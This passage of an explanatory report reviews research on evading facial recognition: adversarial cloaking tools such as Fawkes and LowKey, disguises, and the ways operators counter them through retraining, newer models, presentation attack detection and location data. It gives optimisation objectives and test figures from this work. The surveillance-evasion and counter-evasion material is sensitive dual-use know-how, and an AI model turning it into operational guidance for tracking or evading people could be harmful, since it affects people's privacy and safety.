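The best-known cloaking tool is Fawkes, from the University of Chicago. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe how it works. The software first selects a target, a person in a public dataset whose embeddings are very different from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs with one of the target's and searches for a small change δ that minimises

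d( f(x + δ), f(t) ), with the visible size of δ at most ρ

where x is the user's photograph, t is the target's, f is the surrogate model and d is the distance between the two embeddings. The limit ρ uses a measure of visible difference between images. To people, the cloaked photograph should still look like the user, but its embedding is close to the target's.

Suppose an operator puts the cloaked photograph in a gallery of 10,000 people, and a new, unaltered photograph of the woman scores only 0.20 against it. In the earlier example, the best-scoring stranger in a gallery that size typically reached 0.26, so the search would return a stranger. In a gallery of ten strangers, the best would typically score about 0.11, and the woman would still come first. Shan and colleagues found a similar effect, with cloaking preventing recognition 68% of the time when a recogniser could identify only two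 people and over 99% of the time when it could identify more than six.

The target doesn't need to be in the gallery. The cloak only has to move the woman's stored embedding far enough from her real one that somebody else's is closer or, if the system has a threshold, that her score falls below it.

LowKey, a tool by Cherepanova and colleagues, alters a photograph to move its embedding as far as possible from the original in four networks at once, without aiming for a target person. It penalises visible changes. It also measures the distance after blurring the altered photograph, which favours smoother changes that an operator can't easily filter out. The calculation includes face detection and alignment because a commercial recogniser will crop the photograph before computing an embedding.

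### What the two tools achieved on commercial services

Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes with 82 photographs of one of the researchers. They uploaded 50 to each of three commercial services and then tried to identify the researcher in the other 32, which they had not altered. Without cloaking, all three services recognised the researcher every time. An ordinary cloak prevented recognition in 100% of the test photographs on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and none on Face++.

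The team then calculated the cloaks on a surrogate model trained to resist small alterations. Faint quirks have little effect on such a model, so the software had to find changes that also affected other networks. These cloaks prevented recognition in every test photograph on all three services.

Cherepanova and colleagues object that this test involved one person and a gallery of only 50 images. They ran a larger test with photographs of 530 celebrities and cloaked every gallery photograph of 100 of them. The Amazon gallery also held a million photographs of other people. A second test used full-size photographs of ten people. The figures are the percentage of searches that found the right person. For the full-size photographs, LowKey was at its strongest setting.

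| Gallery photographs | Amazon, ranked first | Amazon, in the top 50 | Microsoft, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, unaltered | 93.7 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Main test, Fawkes | 77.5 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| Main test, LowKey | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Full-size, unaltered | 89.0 | 98.5 | 86.0 |
| Full-size, LowKey | 11.0 | 32.5 | 0.0 |

Fawkes hardly affected the top-50 results, even at its highest protection setting. The two teams' results may differ partly because the teams measured success differently. Amazon's service reports a match when a score exceeds a threshold, so Shan and colleagues would count a cloak as successful if it lowered the score to just below that threshold. Cherepanova and colleagues ranked the candidates, so they would count the same cloak as a failure if the right person still ranked near the top.

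LowKey did far better, but Amazon still listed the right person in about a third of searches when the photographs were full-size. That fell to 11% when the gallery held only five photographs of each person. LowKey also visibly changes skin texture and adds spots. When the researchers weakened the alteration to make the main test's photographs look better, the share of searches in which Amazon listed the right person among its top 50 results rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

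### Training on cloaked photographs

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking can't protect people for long, however well it works when they publish a photograph. The user has to choose an alteration before publishing, and the operator who collects the photograph can decide how to process it then or years later. The paper tests two ways an operator could exploit this.

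The first is to train the network on cloaked photographs. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so an operator can run them without knowing how they work. The researchers cloaked copies of photographs of 265 celebrities, then trained a network to recognise each person in both the originals and the cloaked copies. This taught it to give cloaked and ordinary photographs of the same person similar embeddings.

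The researchers tested the network on people whose photographs it hadn't trained on. In each trial, one person cloaked all their own photographs in the gallery, and the software searched for that person using unaltered ones. Before the extra training, 55% to 77% of searches for people who had cloaked their photographs failed, compared with 8% for people who hadn't. After the training, people who had used LowKey or either version of Fawkes were no harder to identify than anyone else.

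The operator's task is easier than general adversarial training, which tries to prepare a network for adversaries who can adapt their attacks to it. Here, the cloaks are already in the collected photographs, so they can't change in response to the training.

The researchers also trained a small network to detect cloaking, using photographs of 25 people. In photographs of 20 other people, it detected 99.8% of those cloaked with LowKey or Fawkes's strongest setting, with almost no false alarms. A detector trained only on Fawkes caught 99.8% of the photographs cloaked with LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey caught 44% of those cloaked with Fawkes. An operator could use a detector to discard cloaked photographs and keep any uncloaked ones. The researchers warn that police might also take an interest in people who had tried to hide.

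A cloaking tool could add secret random variation for each user, so that training a model on one person's cloaks wouldn't help it defeat another's, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to do this. Fawkes 1.0 selects its surrogate models at random, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), but it also failed against the retrained network.

### Waiting for a better model

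The second strategy requires no knowledge of cloaking. The operator keeps the photographs, waits for a better embedding model and re-indexes the gallery with it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this by searching cloaked photographs with models that had never been trained on cloaked images.

| Embedding model | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
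| WebFace | Works | Works | Works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Works | Works |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Works | Works |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Adapted CLIP (January 2021) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Works" means that the cloak often prevented identification, though not necessarily every time. The original Fawkes substantially affected only WebFace, the model its designers had used as a surrogate. Version 1.0 used Celeb1M as its surrogate and prevented every identification by that model, but it failed on MagFace, which was trained on the same photographs with a different loss. Evidently, a cloak that works on one model can fail on another with similar training data.

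The results give less support to waiting for a newer model than the paper suggests. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, so Fawkes's failure on it shows that a cloak can fail on an unfamiliar model, not necessarily a later one. LowKey still worked on MagFace, the newest model in the test built specifically for faces. Only CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted for faces, defeated LowKey.

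Training CLIP on faces in the usual way raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs above 95%, but removed most of its resistance to cloaking. Doing well on both kinds of photograph required blending the weights of the original and retrained networks, which gave 92% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 84% on those cloaked with LowKey. An operator who simply bought a newer face recognition product might not have got that resistance.

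To cover a longer period, the researchers also tested networks that recognise everyday objects. They altered photographs to defeat four networks from around 2015, which then never had the right label among their top five. A network from December 2015 had the right label in its top five for 36% of the altered photographs, compared with 93% of ordinary ones. For a network from October 2020, the figures were 86% and 97%. Newer networks did not always do better, and some from 2019 did worse than one from 2018, but every later network was harder to fool than the original four.

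A more resistant model may be slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, which could deter operators if few people use cloaks. The researchers therefore tested a system that runs the accurate model first and the resistant one only when the best match has a low score. They set the cut-off so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs went through both models. This combination was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary photographs and also resisted cloaks.

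### Why an updated cloak comes too late

Shan and colleagues had already conceded part of this argument, writing that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof and that a later workaround would expose photographs people had already published. They expected cloaking to improve along with recognisers. In one test, a network trained heavily to resist alterations reduced the protection rate to 64%, but a more visible cloak restored it to 100%.

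Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a better cloak helps only with new photographs. They cloaked half of a person's photographs with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. Celeb1M still identified people in 94% of searches, although version 1.0 alone defeated it every time. The search needs only one close match, and the photographs cloaked with the original Fawkes provided it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new model has a 30% chance of defeating a given cloak. If the upgrades are independent, which they may not be, the cloak survives one upgrade 70% of the time and five upgrades only 17% of the time. Even if they aren't independent, the chance of survival can only fall with each upgrade, because an operator who finds a model that works on the old photographs can keep using it. Those photographs stay useful for years because a person's face changes slowly.

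A single uncloaked photograph can have the same effect as an old, broken cloak. Shan and colleagues found that protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photographs were uncloaked, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one uncloaked photograph was enough to defeat current cloaking tools. Shan and colleagues proposed adding a second account with photographs of someone else, altered so that their embeddings are close to the user's real one. The recogniser may then give the second account's name. When they tested this for a user who knew the operator's model, protection stayed above 87% when under 31% of the user's photographs were uncloaked.

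Many people can't avoid having clean photographs in a gallery. Wenger and colleagues reported in 2021 that the FBI's system covered nearly 200 million US residents, largely through driving licence photographs. They also described operators adding probe photographs to the gallery after identifying the people in them, as US border authorities do with pictures of foreign travellers. Shan and colleagues expected Fawkes to be less effective against agencies with legal access to such images. Even perfect cloaking of social media photographs would give little protection to someone whose identity card photograph is already in a police gallery.

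Cherepanova and colleagues likewise say that specially built systems may bypass LowKey, and advise users to stay cautious about what they publish. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation rather than cloaking tools. A defender of cloaking quoted by the University of Chicago's computer science department argues that companies will exploit loopholes in any law, and that tools like Fawkes fill the gap. That is a reasonable case for using both legislation and cloaking, but an old cloak may still fail against a newer model.

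### Newer cloaking tools

Researchers have continued to develop cloaks. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective alterations to images, cites new methods for faces from as late as 2025. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) proposes more varied alterations to counter recognisers that change their strategy over time.

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents FaceCloak, which learns a person's cloak from one photograph. In its designers' tests on six recognition networks, it did better than 11 earlier methods in nearly every comparison. In one case, it stopped 97.9% of searches from ranking the right person first. *AuraMask* reports that its filters trained against two networks were as effective as LowKey and more effective than Fawkes.

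These results show progress in transfer between networks, but they provide little evidence about newer ones. The third network in *AuraMask*'s test, FaceNet, is a design from 2015. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), a method for impersonation in image files, also uses FaceNet as one of its four test networks. A cloak published in 2026 cannot have been tested against the models of 2028, and the older tools that have been tested against later models give little reason for confidence. DIYPhotography's *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that Fawkes is still available but is starting to show its age.

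*AuraMask* also reports that protection drops when both photographs in a comparison carry the same filter. The filter apparently moves both embeddings in a similar direction, so they stay close together. The same could happen with a disguise. If the police identify a painted protester by other means and add the painted image to the gallery, wearing the same paint at the next march might help the software recognise the protester.

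### Searching old footage again

The police can search archived footage of a disguised person again whenever they get a better model, but the wearer can't change the disguise in the footage. A cloaked photograph has the same weakness. Cloaking alters the gallery photograph, whereas here the operator probably has a clean gallery photograph and an altered probe.

Petrelli and colleagues retested their 2023 clips with newer models. Within six months, recognition of white volunteers in the snood with lines had risen from 18% to 76%. A search of a national gallery would be harder, but a snood that kept someone anonymous on the day of filming might not do so if the same footage were searched six months later.

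The goggles, which hid part of the face completely, lost little of their effect. Paint leaves most of the face's shape visible, and its effect depends on how the network responds to it, so paint is more likely than a solid covering to fail against a new network. However, Wei and colleagues note that recognition in video can also use body shape and the way a person walks, which a face covering doesn't hide.

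Investigators can search the footage with several models and examine the candidates from each. If five models each return ten candidates, an examiner has up to 50 faces to check for each person in the footage, which is practical for one suspect but not for a whole crowd.

### When the operator can't search again

The argument assumes that the operator still has the image. If a company stored only the embedding of a cloaked photograph, a new model has no image to process, and converting the embedding to suit the new model would probably preserve the error the cloak caused. But the company could collect the photograph again if it is still online. Police can't film a past march again, so if they delete the recording before they get a model that defeats the disguise, the disguise has worked. Protesters usually can't check whether the recording has been deleted.

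It also assumes that the operator upgrades. Wenger and colleagues point out that many companies and government agencies buy or license their embedding models because training one takes a lot of photographs and computing. A police force using a product it can't modify may have to wait for its supplier to retrain the network or release a new one, and a cloak that defeats the current version will keep working until then. Even temporary protection can be valuable to someone who only needs to avoid a stalker for a few months. But a user who doesn't know which model the operator runs won't know when the protection has ended.

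A person facing live cameras can change disguise for each occasion. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that this kind of evasion favours the person in disguise, because the operator has to commit to a model before the person chooses what to wear. A protester could wear a different design at every march and leave the police little time to adapt. But Wei and colleagues note that the wearer can't adjust a pattern once it is in use. The advantage also ends once the police save the recording, because they can search it again with a newer model.

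Even then, changing disguises limits the damage when one fails. If a new model defeats the cloaking on one photograph, the operator has a usable gallery entry for every future search. If it defeats the face paint someone wore at a march in October, it places them at that march. It doesn't automatically identify them in footage from November, when they wore a different disguise, unless the police link the two by their coat, a companion or the way they walk.

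## Can operators detect a disguise or train against it?

An operator can detect disguises, so that staff can stop the wearer or take a closer look, or train the recogniser to identify people despite them. Detection is practical at a passport gate, where every traveller has to show a bare face. On a street, detecting a disguise doesn't tell the police who is wearing it.

### Detecting a false or disguised face

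Presentation attack detection is software or sensors that check whether someone has faked or disguised the face in front of the camera. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines a presentation attack broadly, so that it includes both holding up a photograph of a phone's owner and wearing makeup to avoid a watchlist. Part 3 of the standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine.
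- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the software flags as attacks.

The software flags images that score above a threshold, which involves the same kind of trade-off as matching.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 algorithms from 45 developers. All of them tried to detect impersonation, but only 27 also tried to detect evasion, NIST's term for dodging. The test used about 21,000 images of undisguised people and 20,000 images of nine types of attack. NIST named only three of the types, which several developers' algorithms detected well. It kept the other six secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they included makeup.

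This table gives the share of evasion attacks that the software missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of undisguised people. The last column shows the results for a single algorithm, from the Korean developer Kakao Brain.

| Attack | Best algorithm for that attack | Kakao Brain's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 0% | 1.4% |
| Printed or displayed photograph | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| The same, with the edges and hands out of view | 6% | 12% |
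| Flexible silicone mask | 5% | 57% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 13% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | 12% | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 62% | 82% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 14% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | 5.2% | 10.7% |

The middle column is optimistic because it is based on the best algorithm for each attack, while an operator usually buys one product. Kakao Brain's algorithm was the best at detecting four of the attacks, but it missed most silicone masks and most type 4 attacks.

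The software was generally worse at detecting evasion than impersonation, even when the attacks were the same. CyberLink's algorithm missed 1.2% of type 7 attacks when checking for impersonation and 52% when checking for evasion. Developers may have put more work into detecting impersonation because banks and phone makers want to keep impostors out.

Newer tests also focus on people trying to prove an identity. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security's latest benchmarks cover identity checks, selfie matching, presentation attacks and deepfakes. The best entry in the 2024 LivDet-Face competition had an average error of 4.93%, according to Biometric Update's *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark*. The vendor Mitek says its software took the top three places for still images in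 2026, against printed faces, screens and 3D masks, but the error rates aren't available.

Laboratory tests of individual products can be very small. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes one with 100 attacks of four kinds and 40 genuine presentations by eight people. Even a product that stops all 100 attacks could have a true miss rate of about 3%, and the test provides little evidence about how it would handle other kinds of attack.

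### Why detection works better at a gate

The people in NIST's images cooperated, each standing alone near the centre of the picture, with a neutral expression, in front of a fixed camera. A passport gate can arrange the same conditions and add other checks. Schuckers (2025) lists the standard's categories, which include measuring an involuntary response, such as the pupil's reaction to a random stimulus, and asking for a voluntary one, such as a blink at a particular moment. These checks can expose a photograph or a screen, but they are less useful against makeup because a person wearing it can also blink.

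A false alarm at a gate is easy to resolve, because an officer can look at the traveller or ask them to take something off. Suppose instead that 20 of 10,000 passers-by on a street are in disguise, and the software misses 13% of disguises and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 17 people in disguise and 100 who are not, and officers would have to stop all 117 or so to find out who they are. At a march where thousands of people wear face paint, police can already see the paint, so flagging every painted face correctly would give them no new information.

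NIST also counted an image as a detected attack if the software failed to process it. This rule makes sense at a gate, where the traveller can try again. A street camera records many blurred faces and turned heads, so the same rule could flag large numbers of people who were walking past.

Makeup causes a further problem because wearing it isn't suspicious. Engineers can train a classifier on photographs of people with and without cosmetics to detect makeup from colour and skin texture, but on a street it would flag many people who wear makeup to work. In the Ben-Gurion experiment, both the calculated and the random makeup looked natural, so detecting cosmetics alone would not distinguish them.

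Software can instead compare the new image with a stored photograph of the same person and check whether makeup has changed the apparent shape of the face. At a gate, the passport supplies that photograph. A street system can't select the right photograph without first identifying the person.

### Recognising people in masks

The best evidence that developers can adapt to a disguise comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when millions of people began covering the same part of the face. NIST tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks. According to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered by masks*, even the best had error rates between 5% and 50%.

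In November 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. In a one-to-one test, each algorithm compared a traveller's unmasked application photograph with a border-crossing photograph of the same person to which a mask had been added. The threshold allowed one false match in 100,000.

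In NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, the best algorithms failed to match 0.3% to 0.5% of people without masks and 2.4% to 5% of people with them. The largest masks covered about 70% of the face. Some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten in a few months. NIST compares the best results on masked faces with those for uncovered faces in 2017.

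The improvement was uneven. The median error rate fell by only about 25%, and some newer algorithms that did well on bare faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. NIST didn't know which developers had prepared for masks, and a few older algorithms remained among the most accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from generally better embedding models, but a tenfold fall in error rates within months suggests that some developers had worked on masks specifically.

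Masks that sat higher on the face caused more errors. For the median newer algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied the error rate by about 6, one at the usual height by 20, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 30. None of the masks hid the eyes, so these results don't conflict with Petrelli and colleagues' finding that goggles still worked against newer software.

Newer software also performed much better on real fabric in Petrelli and colleagues' 2024 retest of the snoods. NIST's test was easier than theirs because its masks were digital and plain, and the travellers were mostly looking at the camera. A threshold that allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons is also too lenient for many searches. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it would produce a false alert for about one passer-by in ten.

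### Training on a known disguise

A developer can train a network to recognize masked faces by adding masks to training photographs and keeping the same name labels. Training with the usual loss then moves each person's masked and unmasked embeddings closer together. The network learns to rely more on the eyes and forehead, because the lower face is covered in the masked photographs and can't help reduce the loss there.

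Ngan and colleagues describe another design, which combines detection with recognition. If the software detects a mask, it computes an embedding from only the area around the eyes and compares it with a stored embedding of the same area, so the mask's colour and pattern have much less influence on the score. If it detects no mask, it compares the whole face.

Developers could train networks on painted faces in the same way, using Borsukiewicz and colleagues' software for laying stripes and chevrons over photographs to produce the training images. Paint leaves more of the face visible than a mask does, so a network trained on painted faces might recognise them at least as well as masked ones. Nobody has shown this for a police system, but in Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, training on cloaked photographs removed the protection of cloaking.

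Adding disguised images to the gallery can also cause false matches. When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms in Ngan and colleagues' test produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as they did without masks at the same threshold, probably because two people in similar masks look more alike. If police stored pictures of painted protesters, the software might confuse people wearing the same design. Algorithms from Idemia and Pensees had nearly the same false match rate with and without masks, so developers can avoid the problem.

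Masks were also an easy disguise to train on because they all cover roughly the same area and nobody redesigned them to defeat the new software. However, someone with access to a retrained network can calculate a new disguise pattern to defeat it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares the network for this by calculating new patterns throughout training. The developer looks for the network weights w that minimise

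average over x of [ max over δ of L( f_w(x + M × δ), y ) ]

Here x is a training photograph, y is the person in it and L is the ordinary training loss. As in the dodging objective, δ is the pattern and M confines it to an allowed region. For each photograph, the software first searches for the pattern that most increases the current network's loss. It then adjusts the weights so that the network recognizes the person better despite the pattern, and repeats both steps with the next photographs.

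The search makes training slower. If it takes ten steps per photograph, and each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary weight update, training needs about 11 times as much computing as it would without the search. Kilany and Mahfouz add that the resulting network can still be vulnerable to kinds of attack that the training did not include.

Adversarial training can also make the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. To resist a pattern, the network has to give less weight to details that a pattern can easily change, such as fine skin texture, and some of those details help tell people apart.

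*Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) measured both the benefit and the drawback. It tested networks that recognise people in near-infrared light, which humans can't see and which Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello also use. Some researchers had expected these systems to be harder to fool, because near-infrared images vary less with the surrounding light. The network compared each image with a gallery of about 360 people.

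To make the defended version, the researchers retrained the network on faces with a rectangular adversarial patch. They then computed eyeglass frames to fool each version. Three people wore the frames in a dark room, and the tests used ten photographs of each person. The researchers also added glasses to image files.

| Measure | Undefended network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs identified correctly | 99.80% | 99.56% |
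| Impersonation with worn glasses | 96.66% | 36.66% |
| Dodging with worn glasses | 100% | 96.66% |
| Impersonation in image files | 91.01% | 52.66% |
| Dodging in image files | 100% | 100% |

The paper also gives an average impersonation rate of 77.77%, but that covers six networks, including the defended one. The like-for-like fall is from 96.66% to 36.66%. The size of this fall is uncertain because one wearer impersonated the target in all ten photographs against the defended network, while the other two succeeded in only one photograph between them.

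The defense more than doubled the error rate on ordinary faces, from 0.20% to 0.44%, though the absolute increase is small. An operator searching millions of faces might not accept that to catch a few people in patterned glasses. Running the defended network only when the ordinary one finds no strong match, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did for cloaking, could reduce the added errors.

### Why dodging is harder to stop

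In Cohen and Sharif's test, a wearer trying to impersonate someone had to score higher against that person than against everyone else in the gallery. For a wearer trying to dodge recognition, any one of about 360 people only had to outscore the wearer's own entry.

Dodging also requires a smaller change than impersonation when the system uses a threshold. Suppose a woman normally scores 0.70 against her own photograph and 0 against a stranger's, and the threshold is 0.42. On an undefended network, one pattern lowers her score against her own photograph to 0.10, and another raises her score against the stranger's to 0.50. If adversarial training halves both effects, her score against the stranger's photograph reaches only 0.25, so impersonation fails. Her score against her own photograph falls to 0.40, just low enough to prevent a match.

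Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because raising it hinders impersonation but helps dodging.

The defence did weaken dodging in one respect. In the image-file tests, it narrowed the average gap between the top-scoring person and the wearer's own entry from 0.50 to 0.36. A smaller gap could leave the wearer higher on a ranked list, though somebody else still came first.

Cohen and Sharif's results for transfer, where glasses calculated on one network are tested on another, are more relevant to a march. Dodging glasses were calculated on each of two undefended networks from the same family as the defended one. They fooled the other undefended network in 63% or 43% of photographs, depending on which network they were calculated on, and the defended network in 63% or 40%. The defence made almost no difference, though the comparison is rough because there were only three wearers. In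 image files the defence helped more, reducing transfer from about 99% to between 69% and 77%.

These figures do not show that dodging is unstoppable. The training used rectangles but the test used glasses, so training on glasses might have worked better. The dodging success rates also count single photographs taken in one room. Cohen and Sharif say operators could immediately start having human supervisors check that people aren't wearing accessories, though they consider this relatively expensive.

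### Examiners and other traces

An analyst can also correct errors in finding or locating a face before the software tries to recognise it, as Ngan and colleagues note in their mask study. If paint prevents the detector from finding a face in recorded footage, the analyst can draw the box and mark the eyes by hand. The embedding model then processes the face as usual, so a disguise that works only on the detector no longer helps.

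If the footage is sharp enough, an examiner can also use it to compare ears, scars or moles with the candidate's, since the paint may not cover them. More cameras give the examiner more angles to choose from and the software more chances of a match.

A disguise can itself help identify the person wearing it. Ngan and colleagues mention a suggestion that someone who always wears the same patterned mask would be easier to recognize, although they don't want developers to pursue the idea.

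Operators can use clothing to link a person's appearances on different cameras on the same day. The software computes an embedding from the whole body instead of the face, so a bright coat or an unusual bag may affect the match more than face paint does. Gait software analyses how someone's outline moves as they walk. Police are more likely to have a photograph of a person than a recording of their walk, so gait is more useful for linking two pieces of footage than for identifying someone.

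Police can get names from phone location data without using the face. Mobile networks record which masts a phone connects to, and police with legal access to those records can list the phones that were near a march. The list will include residents and passers-by, but it is much more useful when combined with a weak face match.

For example, suppose a disguise pushes the right person down to 150th in a face search that returns 200 candidates, and 1% of the people in the gallery had a phone near the march at the time. By chance, about two of the 199 wrong candidates will be on the phone list. If the right person is on it too, investigators will have about three people to check instead of 200, even though the disguise lowered the face score as intended.
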